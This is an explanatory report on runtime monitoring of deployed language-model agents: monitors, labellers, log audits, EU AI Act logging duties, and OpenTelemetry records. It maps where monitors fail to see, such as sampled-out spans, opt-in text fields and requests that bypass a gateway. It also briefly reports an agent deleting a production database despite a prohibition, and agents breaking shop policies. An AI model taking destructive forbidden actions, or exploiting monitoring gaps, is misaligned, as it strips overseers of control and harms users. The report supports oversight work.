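# Runtime verification and monitoring of deployed language models for external compliance systems

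## What is runtime verification, and why apply it to a language model in use?

Runtime verification is a method for checking whether a running system follows a precisely stated rule. A separate program, the monitor, reads a record of what the system does and reports whether the system has kept the rule so far. Computer scientists developed the method for conventional software. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because companies that use these models have legal and commercial reasons to show auditors, regulators and their own compliance staff what the models did.

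### A language model as a service

A language model generates text in response to text. The software around it usually builds a reply by choosing each piece at random from continuations to which the model assigns a high probability, so the same input can produce different replies. In business use, one organisation (the provider) supplies the model as a service and another (the deployer) uses it in its own work. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages.

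According to developer documentation from Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, a model can describe actions outside the conversation, such as sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can perform them. A tool is other software. A tool call is the model's structured request to run that software, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Under the default setting in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model either calls a tool or replies directly on each turn, and the deployer can use the system prompt to make tool calls more or less likely. Some tools run on the deployer's computers and others, such as web search, run on Anthropic's. A model that acts through tool calls over many steps is an agent.

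An imaginary online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up customers and orders, change addresses and send emails. The shop has a rule that once a customer has asked for erasure of their personal data, the agent must not mention that data again. Researchers test agents in similar settings. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) is a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under written policies. Its retail part has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents. The retail agent has 15 tools, 7 of which can change the database.

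### Events, traces, properties and verdicts

The runtime verification community formed around a workshop founded in 2001, according to *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018), though people had monitored programs under other names long before. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A trace is the ordered list of events, or recorded steps, from one session.

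In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) monitor agents using only four kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. The model's internal reasoning is not recorded. Bartocci and colleagues point out that choosing the events is already part of writing the rule. If the shop records the agent's replies but not the emails it sends through a tool, no monitor can find a breach in an email.

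A property is a rule stated so that a monitor can judge a trace against it. Mathematically, it is the set of acceptable traces. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish the property from the specification, the text that describes it, because English text may fail to identify exactly one property. For example, "Do not mention the customer's data" leaves open whether a first name counts and whether the agent may repeat an address the customer has just typed. Somebody at the shop must decide this before a program can check the rule.

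Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent about a parcel. The agent looks up the order and replies that the parcel is on its way to 12 Mill Lane. The customer then asks the shop to delete everything it holds on them, and the agent confirms the request. A few messages later the customer asks how to return a jacket, and the agent replies that a courier can collect it from 12 Mill Lane. The first mention of the address was fine, but the second is a breach because it comes after the deletion request, which can't be detected from the wording of the reply alone.

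Until that last reply, the correct verdict is "inconclusive". Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor with only two verdicts, true and false, misleads its users, because a rule against some bad event looks true until the event occurs. They therefore use three verdicts: satisfied, violated and inconclusive. They say a good monitor should report "satisfied" or "violated" as soon as, and only when, no later event could change that verdict. For the erasure rule, this means the verdict on an open session is either inconclusive or violated, and the rule is satisfied only once the session has closed without a breach.

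Runtime verification in this strict sense stops at detection. Blocking the reply, or repairing the damage, needs further machinery on top of the monitor.

### Proof, tests and dashboards

Runtime verification descends from model checking, in which a program uses a mathematical description of a system to search every possible execution for one that breaks a given rule. A successful check covers all runs, observed or not. A runtime monitor checks only whether a single observed execution, called a trace, follows the rule. Leucker and Schallhart note that this often takes less computation. Monitoring also needs no description of the system's internals, so it works on black boxes. However, a verdict on one session doesn't establish whether any other session follows the rule.

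Engineers lack the mathematical description they would need to formally verify a language model. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, calls formal verification before deployment impractical because the models' reasoning is opaque, their output is random and they are continually updated. Nobody can work out every sentence a model might produce for a shop's customers from its billions of parameters, and a proof about this month's version might not hold for the next one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reaches the same judgement about whole pipelines that contain a language model, but limits it to current techniques. It treats runtime verification as a complement to proof. Engineers can still prove properties of the conventional code around the model, for instance that the address tool refuses any call without a customer number.

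Testing before release works on language models, and deployers rely on it. A test suite runs the system on a finite set of inputs and compares the results with what the testers expect. Leucker and Schallhart regard runtime verification as a passive form of testing in which real users supply the inputs. They call it "testing forever" if the monitor stays in the finished product.

The case for continuing to check a system after release is stronger when its output is partly random. In *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues ran agents several times on the same task with the same database. Only the sampling of the agent's and the simulated customer's messages differed between trials, yet the outcomes varied. They measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that k independent trials of a task all succeed. With c successes in n trials, the estimate for one task is the number of ways to choose k trials from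 the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For an agent that succeeds in 9 trials out of 10, the estimated chance that five trials all succeed is 126/252, or one half. A shop holds far more than five conversations a day, and an agent with the same code and system prompt can comply in one conversation and fail in the next.

The usual way to get a model to follow the rules is to write them into the system prompt, which reduces such failures but does not eliminate them. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study on the same benchmark, the agent's system prompt contains the shop policies word for word, yet the worked example of a failed retail task still includes a policy violation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also lists policy violations among the realistic failures that customer-service tasks reveal.

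Models follow instructions less reliably when given more of them. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, cite a benchmark on which models followed more than 90% of instructions when given one, but fewer than 60% when given six. They estimate that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to over 2,000 distinct rules. They also describe an April 2026 case in which a coding agent deleted a firm's production database although its system prompt explicitly forbade destructive operations.

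Pitis and colleagues have a second objection to relying on the prompt, which may matter more for compliance. Even when the agent obeys, the deployer receives only its answer and has no record to show an auditor of which rules applied and which passed or failed.

Most companies already watch their deployed software through dashboards that plot response times, error rates, costs and customer ratings. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish monitoring in the loose sense, which implies only that someone observes behaviour, from verification, which implies correctness with respect to some property, though they concede that their field does not use the two words consistently. The reply about the courier would look fine on a dashboard because it arrived quickly, raised no error and probably pleased the customer.

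### What changes when the output is free text

Monitors for conventional software read events with a fixed meaning, such as "file opened" or "light turned green". In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) identify fixed meaning as the assumption that fails for language models, because their output is unstructured text that a person or program must interpret before a rule can apply. "We'll pick it up from your place on Mill Lane" and "the courier has your address on file" are both relevant to the erasure rule, but a programmer could not list all such phrasings in advance.

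An extra component, the labeller, therefore reads the text and decides which facts hold at each step. For the shop, it needs to detect two facts, "erasure requested" and "customer data mentioned". A labeller can be a simple pattern matcher, a trained classifier or another language model. It sometimes has to read earlier messages, since "yes, please do that" is an erasure request only if it answers a question about erasing data.

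The labeller introduces a new source of error. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never wrongly reports a violation or a satisfaction, but the proof assumes a perfect labeller that finds every relevant fact and adds no false ones. If the labeller overlooks the mention of Mill Lane, the monitor judges a breach compliant, which is a false pass. If it mistakes the shop's own address for the customer's, the monitor can raise a false alarm.

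How much interpretation a monitor needs depends on the kind of rule. Ferrando distinguishes three kinds of monitoring for language models, in a paper that sets out a research programme and reports no experiments:

- Syntactic monitoring filters the output for forbidden words or patterns. The shop could search every reply after an erasure request for the customer's exact email address. The search is cheap and easy to explain to an auditor, and it misses any paraphrase.
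- Semantic monitoring enforces rules about meaning and order in a particular domain. The full erasure rule belongs here, because it depends on what the customer asked for earlier and on what the reply reveals.
- Predictive monitoring estimates whether a violation is coming. One method that Alamdari and colleagues describe is to have the model generate several candidate continuations and count how many would break the rule. If the customer asks where the last parcel went, and three of five sampled replies contain the old address, the estimated risk is 60%.

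The last kind gives a probability rather than a finding about what happened, so it is more useful to a deployer who wants to step in early than to an auditor checking whether the shop kept its rule.

### Live monitoring and log audit

A monitor can run while the agent works or afterwards on stored traces, which is called a log audit. Both use the same logic. Alamdari and colleagues define a log auditor as a program that returns the verdict after the first event, after the first two, and so on to the end of the trace. They observe that any monitor becomes a log auditor when it is run on longer and longer prefixes of the log.

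A live monitor can check only the conversation so far, and it has to be fast, especially if the agent waits for its verdict before each step. An audit, as Bartocci and colleagues describe it, puts no such load on the running system and usually has complete traces, which it can also read backwards. But Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a verdict on a recorded execution cannot prevent any effect in that execution. An overnight audit could reveal that the shop's agent recited an erased address, and the shop could then notify the customer or fix the agent.

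An advantage of log audits is that outsiders can repeat them. Kekatos and colleagues replayed thousands of published agent runs through an existing monitor without running any language model, and a regulator with the shop's traces and rule could do the same. Their main finding was that the value of a check depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. This applies to live monitors too. If the log leaves out erasure requests made by telephone, even a flawless monitor will pass sessions that broke the rule.

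### From event to evidence

In the shop, software at the edge of the agent first records the reply about the courier as an event. The labeller reads the reply and attaches the fact "customer data mentioned". The monitor has tracked "erasure requested" since the customer's earlier message, so its verdict changes to violated. The verdict then goes to an external compliance system, which is software outside the model that collects events and verdicts as evidence for compliance staff, auditors or regulators.

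A verdict alone would be weak evidence, so the monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built also provides a witness, a list of the steps at which the rule's status changed. Each entry includes the input, the output and the labeller's facts for that step. For the shop's session, the witness has two entries, the erasure request and the reply that broke the rule. An auditor who doubts the verdict can read those two entries and judge whether the labeller labelled them correctly.

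Some events in the witness record only a claim, which limits what the witness can prove. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that somebody has approved an action is not evidence of the approval. Similarly, if the shop's agent writes "I have deleted your data", the trace shows only that the agent wrote the sentence. Evidence of the deletion has to come from the database tool's result.

If the shop keeps an unedited witness as evidence, it also keeps the address that the customer wanted erased. In Ferrando's design, each monitor receives only selected fields of an event and the software can redact the rest, but the selected fields must include whatever the rule depends on. If two traces look identical after redaction but should get different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the redacted versions cannot tell them apart. The shop could safely replace "12 Mill Lane" with a marker that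 reads "this customer's address", but deleting the words outright would also remove the breach from the record.

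## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

A law can require a company to keep logs of its AI system, hand them over when an authority requests them, or give an overseer a live connection that delivers events as they happen. An external compliance system could serve any of these requirements, but only the last requires data to leave the company while the AI system runs. The main European law on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

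### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act treats high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces at a distance. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their own systems.

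The online shop's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk, since answering questions about parcels is not on the list. If so, the Act's logging duties do not apply to it, even though it runs on a general-purpose model. But if the shop built a second system that used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk, and the shop would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

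| Article | Covers | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems | Provider | Build in automatic logging |
| 19 | High-risk systems | Provider | Keep the logs |
| 21 | High-risk systems | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs on request |
| 26 | High-risk systems | Deployer | Keep the logs, monitor, report problems |
| 72 and 73 | High-risk systems | Provider | Monitor after release, report serious incidents |
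| 92 | General-purpose models | Provider | Give the Commission access for evaluations |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as the hiring system, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19, 21, 26, 73 and 92.

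The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26. It does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But those two articles have little practical effect yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed.

Some systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the shop's hiring system goes into use in 2027, it might never have to keep logs under the Act. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether replacing the underlying language model with a newer version counts as a significant change, which matters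 for systems whose models change every few months.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include logging, retention by providers and access for authorities, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

### What a high-risk system has to log

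Article 12 is a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in the Commission's online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to include the events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
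- helping the provider to monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer to monitor it in operation

For most systems, the article doesn't list particular events to log or prescribe a format, and it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. The exception is remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces on a camera with a watchlist. These must log at least when each use began and ended, which reference database was searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result.

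Everyone else has to work out what to log from the risks of their own system. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, proposes a procedure for this. The provider first defines the system's purpose and any planned changes, then lists the situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification. For each situation, the developers check whether existing logs would reveal it. If not, they define new events, weigh the value of recording them against the burden, and decide how often and in what format to log them.

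One risk of the hiring system is that the model ranks applicants lower when they mention a pregnancy. To detect this, the shop would need timestamped records of the application text, the model's ranking and any correction by the recruiter. The guide also recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes by users, which is close to the trace a monitor needs.

Article 12 requires record-keeping but not monitoring, so a provider could satisfy it with logs that nobody checks. The duties to examine what the system does come from Articles 26 and 72, which do not prescribe a method.

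### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard that covers logging among other subjects.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German electrical engineering association, summarises the drafts as they stood in December 2025. The ISO/IEC draft has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring such as a performance or safety check, and human intervention. The information to log includes error codes and messages, the error's severity, the failed operation, any retries or fallbacks, and how the system recovered. It also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

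Much of this list suits conventional software better than language models. In the earlier example of the shop's agent reciting an erased address, no operation failed and there was nothing to retry. The routine-operation trigger could still capture the reply, but only if the provider chose to log the text of replies. The draft offers a sample data structure in an annex but doesn't require a fixed one, and providers may implement logging in software, hardware or both. This makes the standard easy to fit to different systems, but two companies could follow it and produce logs that an outside auditor can't read with the same program.

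Under the draft, the organisation also sets rules for who may read, write or delete logs. A third party may have access only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee the logs' confidentiality, integrity, availability, secure storage and eventual deletion. VDE's summary mentions no obligation to send logs to anyone.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, ties the technical material to the Act. According to VDE, it covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which logs support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, what to put in the instructions for use, and the special case of remote biometric identification. It distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes in its users or environment. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with implementation.

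Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains how ISO and CEN, the European standards body, divide the work. Since 1991 they have had an agreement to avoid developing the same standard twice. ISO writes the technical specification, and the European standard builds on it and adds an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. That mapping is the basis for a presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. The presumption applies only once the standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, so it doesn't cover drafts.

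National standards bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. On 5 June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. A final draft is normally one ballot away from publication, so ISO/IEC 24970 may have been published since, and a provider should check its status before claiming to follow it.

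### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers and deployers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, as far as those logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets this rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* uses nearly the same wording for deployers.

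The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. *Record-Keeping* reads this to mean that the longer of two conflicting periods always applies. The legal text contains no such rule, and its specific mention of data protection suggests that another law could also shorten the period.

The phrase "under their control" may exclude some records when a supplier hosts the language model. The shop's own servers hold the applications, the instructions to the model and its replies. The supplier's servers may hold further records, such as which model version answered or whether a safety filter intervened. Articles 19 and 21 apply to the shop, as provider of the hiring system, and do not cover the supplier's records.

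The shop therefore has to get what it needs by contract. Article 25(4), which the European Union amended in the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The duty covers suppliers of models and tools, except for free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A shop that wants the supplier's logs for an audit would benefit from naming them in that agreement.

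When a financial institution uses a high-risk system, such as one that assesses whether people can repay a loan, it keeps the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial-services law already requires. Complying with that law's governance rules also counts as fulfilling the deployer's general duty to monitor the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the institution's financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act in such cases.

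Police forces have a stricter rule when they use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect. They must document each use in the relevant police file and, on request, make the file available to the data-protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. They must also send both authorities annual reports, which may combine several deployments. The files and reports they share exclude sensitive operational data.

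### Monitoring and reporting after release

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a post-market monitoring system. *Record-Keeping* summarises Article 72 as a duty to systematically collect, document and analyse performance data so that the provider can evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

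The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. Before the Omnibus, the Commission was to prescribe a binding template for this plan. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The stated aim of the change in the Omnibus is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, auditors may see plans that differ widely in what they measure.

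Deployers also monitor their systems, based on the provider's instructions for use. If the shop has reason to think that its hiring system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 requires the shop to suspend use and to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, a deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73's reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

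Article 73 normally gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, and less time in the most severe cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. When a monitor returns a verdict of "violated", somebody still has to decide whether the violation is a serious incident. For example, if a monitor finds that the hiring system ranked applicants before they had given consent, the system broke the shop's rule but may not have broken a law that protects fundamental rights.

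The Omnibus created one further duty for which run-time checks may matter, and it is not limited to high-risk systems. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system is not intended for this can still break the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus's recitals give run-time guardrails, output controls, content filters and abuse detection as examples of possible safeguards, not as a required list. A provider that recorded how its filters performed could show those records to an authority.

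### Handing records over

Article 21, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, contains the clearest duty to hand over logs. When an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority access to the automatically generated logs under the provider's control. The provider must also supply the information and documentation needed to show that the system conforms to the Act. Article 26 gives deployers a general duty to cooperate with authorities but does not specifically require them to hand over logs.

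Article 74 gives authorities access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. Where appropriate, they can get this material remotely through a programming interface, which lets one program request data from another. The provision covers material from development and doesn't mention logs of the running system. Authorities can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

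Other public bodies can obtain records through the market surveillance authority. An equality body investigating hiring discrimination, for instance, can ask the authority for documentation kept under the Act, and the authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The amended Article 77 requires delivery in a machine-readable format, so the equality body could run its own log audit if the material included traces.

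The Omnibus strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act. The Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority would still supervise the shop's hiring system because its model comes from another company.

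Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's authority report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The Office can order operators to explain their AI systems and give it access to them. It can also order them to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance, which could include much more than the logs an operator would otherwise keep. During an inspection, its officials may copy records in any form and seal premises. The Office can appoint independent auditors to help and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on an operator that refuses to comply.

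### Access to general-purpose models

Article 12 has no counterpart for general-purpose models, so the Act doesn't require their providers to log every customer's conversations. Article 55 does require providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track and report serious incidents. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office first requests information from these providers under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model directly.

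The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out that second power. The Commission can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the tests. The request must state the reasons and a deadline. Before the request, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

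The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July 2026 on evaluators' access to models. This access may extend to the model's weights, which are the numerical values it learned in training, and to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also be able to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity so that a provider can't hinder the tests with a very slow connection, and it may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

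All this access lets evaluators test the model with their own inputs. They couldn't use it to find out whether the shop's agent repeated a customer's address last Tuesday. The same rules let the Commission tell the provider to switch off any logging that could track the evaluators' access, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. A provider that advertises a complete log of all model use would then need to account for a lawful gap in it.

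### Does any rule require a live connection?

No provision in these articles, the Omnibus or the July rules requires a company to stream events to an overseer as they happen. Articles 26 and 72 require the deployer and provider, respectively, to do the monitoring themselves. Article 73 requires a report after an incident, and Article 21 requires access to logs on request.

The AI Office's new power to order access to an AI system comes nearest to requiring continuous access. The wording doesn't limit how long the access may last or how often the Office may use it, so a lawyer could argue that the Office may order one operator to provide continuous access for a time. But such an order would apply only to a particular case, and the text doesn't mention a feed of customers' conversations. The Office would also have to respect fundamental rights, and data-protection law limits what an operator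 may share.

A company that streams its agent's events to an outside auditor does so by choice or because a contract requires it. It has a stronger reason to check those events quickly itself, because a deployer must suspend a high-risk system once it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and it can hardly do so in time if it reads its logs twice a year. The deadline in Article 73 is a weaker incentive because the 15 days start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, which will usually be later if it checks less often.

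## Where can monitoring software be attached, and what can it see there?

European law lets providers and deployers decide how they monitor, so the first technical choice is where to connect the monitoring software. The five common places, in order from the user to the model, are: the application's own code, a gateway that forwards the application's requests to the model, an interceptor around tool calls, the provider's export of compliance records, and the provider's serving system (the computers that run the model).

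| Attachment point | What it sees | What it misses | Can it block? | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Messages as the user sees them, the user's identity, the deployer's own data, tool calls | The model's hidden reasoning and internal numbers; any route to the model that developers forgot to cover | Yes | The application's developers |
| Gateway | Full requests and replies, including the system prompt and requests for tool calls | Requests that bypass it; changes the application makes to a reply; what a tool really did | Yes | Whoever configures the company's applications and network |
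| Interceptor around tool calls | Tool names, arguments and results | Ordinary replies; tools on the provider's computers | Yes, before the tool runs | Whoever runs the agent or the tools |
| Provider's compliance interface | Staff use of the provider's own applications | Applications that customers build on the model; hidden reasoning | No, though some allow deletion afterwards | The provider and the owner of the company's account |
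| Provider's serving system | All text entering and leaving the model, hidden reasoning, internal numbers | The effects of tools; the deployer's business data | Yes, even in the middle of a reply | The provider |

### Application, gateway and tool calls

Monitoring code inside the application has access to more information than code anywhere else the shop controls. It can read the text the customer saw, the customer's account number and the shop's own records, so it can check an address in a reply, such as "12 Mill Lane", against the one on file instead of guessing whether it belongs to this customer. Its weakness is that the team being monitored writes it. If developers add a second route to the model, such as a script that drafts emails overnight, they may forget to add the recording code.

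A gateway is a separate server through which a company routes its requests to models. One team can run it for every application, and if only the gateway holds the keys to the provider's service, no application can bypass it. It sees the system prompt, the messages, the model's requests for tool calls and the results that the application sends back to the model. It does not see what the application does with a reply afterwards. If the model writes "your usual address" and the application replaces those words with "12 Mill Lane" before showing the reply, the gateway's record of the reply does not include the address.

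An interceptor sits between the agent and its tools. It receives structured data, which is much easier to check than prose. For example, to check a rule against emailing customers after erasure, it can compare the recipient field with a list. It can also record the database tool's result, which an auditor needs to confirm a deletion. But it would miss the reply about the courier, because the agent wrote that without using a tool. It also has no access to tools that run on the provider's computers.

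Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article by the database company Greptime, explains that the agent's side and the tool's side each produce a record, and by default nothing links them. If a courier firm ran the booking tool, an auditor would have the shop's record that its agent requested a collection and the courier's record that somebody booked one, but nothing to show that the two belong together. If both sides pass along a shared identifier, software can file the tool's record under the agent's.

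### How OpenTelemetry describes a model call

One monitor can read events from several applications if they all record events in a shared format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its operations. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a list of named fields. Spans from the same request share an identifier and together form what OpenTelemetry calls a trace. In runtime verification, a trace is broader and covers a whole session. Each customer message usually starts a new request, so a monitor has to join several OpenTelemetry traces to get one session.

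A working group within the project began defining fields for generative AI in April 2024. According to Greptime, it started with single calls to a model and later added agents, tools, MCP and quality scores. When the shop's agent handles a message, the outer span covers the whole run and contains a span for each model call and each tool, in the order they happened.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns a requirement level to every field in the record of a model call. Only the kind of operation and the name of the provider are always required. Other fields are required when available or only recommended. The text of the conversation is "opt-in", so recording software leaves it out unless somebody switches it on. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that the text is often large and sensitive, storage costs money, and operations staff may have no right to read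 what customers write.

The table below shows a record for the reply that broke the shop's erasure rule. It uses the model-call event that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines alongside the spans. The values are invented, and the levels are those for the same fields on a span.

| Field | Value | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Event name | `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details` | Fixed |
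| Timestamp | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | General field |
| Trace identifier | `7c1e09b2a4d84f6e9a3350c8d1f2b764` | General field |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | `example_ai` | Required |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv_48213` | Required when available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | `example-model` | Required when available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | `example-model-2026-09-14` | Recommended |
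| `gen_ai.response.id` | `resp_90517` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `stop` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1,874 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 19 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The shop's standing instructions, including the erasure rule | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The conversation so far, from the question about the parcel to the question about the jacket | Opt-in |
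| `gen_ai.output.messages` | "A courier can collect the jacket from 12 Mill Lane." | Opt-in |

Without the three opt-in fields, the record shows only that a certain model produced 19 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) at 14:32 and stopped normally, so no labeller could find a breach in it. The span for an email tool includes the tool's name, but its arguments and results are also opt-in. By default, the shop would therefore know that its agent sent an email but not what the email contained.

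A monitor needs the conversation identifier almost as much as the text, because the identifier lets it connect the reply about the courier with the deletion request a few minutes earlier. Recording software includes the identifier only if it is readily available, and OpenTelemetry leaves the task of adding it to developers who manage the conversation history themselves.

The request and response model fields differ because a request often names a model in general terms and the provider chooses the exact version. An auditor can use the response field to find the day the version changed. The provider field is weaker evidence because many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so recording software may write `openai` for a model that another company runs. OpenTelemetry warns that the field may differ from the actual provider.

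Before version 1.37 of the conventions, each message was a separate event. Since then, the message field of a single event has held the entire history that the application sent to the model, which Greptime says makes long conversations easier to search. In the sample record, that history includes the agent's first, harmless mention of 12 Mill Lane. A monitor that treats every message in every event as new would find that mention again after the deletion request and raise a false alarm. To avoid this, the monitor has to compare each event with the previous one and process only what was added.

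For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the span. The shop can then let engineers read the spans while restricting the text to compliance staff. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a format for these references, so an auditor's program needs custom code to follow them. The shop also has to align the deletion schedules for spans and text, because a span without its text can't be labelled again.

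Sampling and shortening messages can also leave gaps in a trace. Engineers often keep only a sample of spans, which is fine for measuring response times, but if the span containing a deletion request is dropped, a later breach of that request looks compliant. They may also shorten long messages, which would remove an address in the last sentence. OpenTelemetry partly addresses these gaps. Where recording software lets the deployer supply code that uploads the text, OpenTelemetry recommends running that code even for spans that sampling drops.

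The format is still changing. Greptime reported that, as of May 2026, the generative AI conventions had the status "Development" and no public date for becoming stable. The project has since moved the conventions' field definitions to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. Recording software that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format until its user opts in to the new one. A company with several applications may therefore collect both formats, and a monitor that knows only the new field names would silently skip events in the old format.

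### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft export

The big providers also offer compliance interfaces, from which a customer's software can fetch records. These records mainly cover what the customer's employees do in the provider's own applications, such as ChatGPT. The shop's agent is different because the shop built it on a model that it calls through a programming interface (API).

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a service available only for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for companies and schools. Only the workspace owner can grant access to the messages in conversations. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes the export as immutable log files that each cover a time window and arrive with "minutes-level latency". Monitoring software can therefore use the files to raise alerts, but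 they arrive too late for it to stop a reply.

Companies that sell software for collecting these logs describe their contents in more detail. Elastic lists conversation messages, requests to connected applications, administrative changes, runs of custom agents, and the prompts, responses and tool calls of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Cribl notes that an "organisation" account, unlike a workspace, gets only two kinds of log, both about connected applications. According to Enkrypt AI, the logs exclude software that a customer's developers build on OpenAI's API. Enkrypt AI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a product that checks such software from inside its request path, but Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction.

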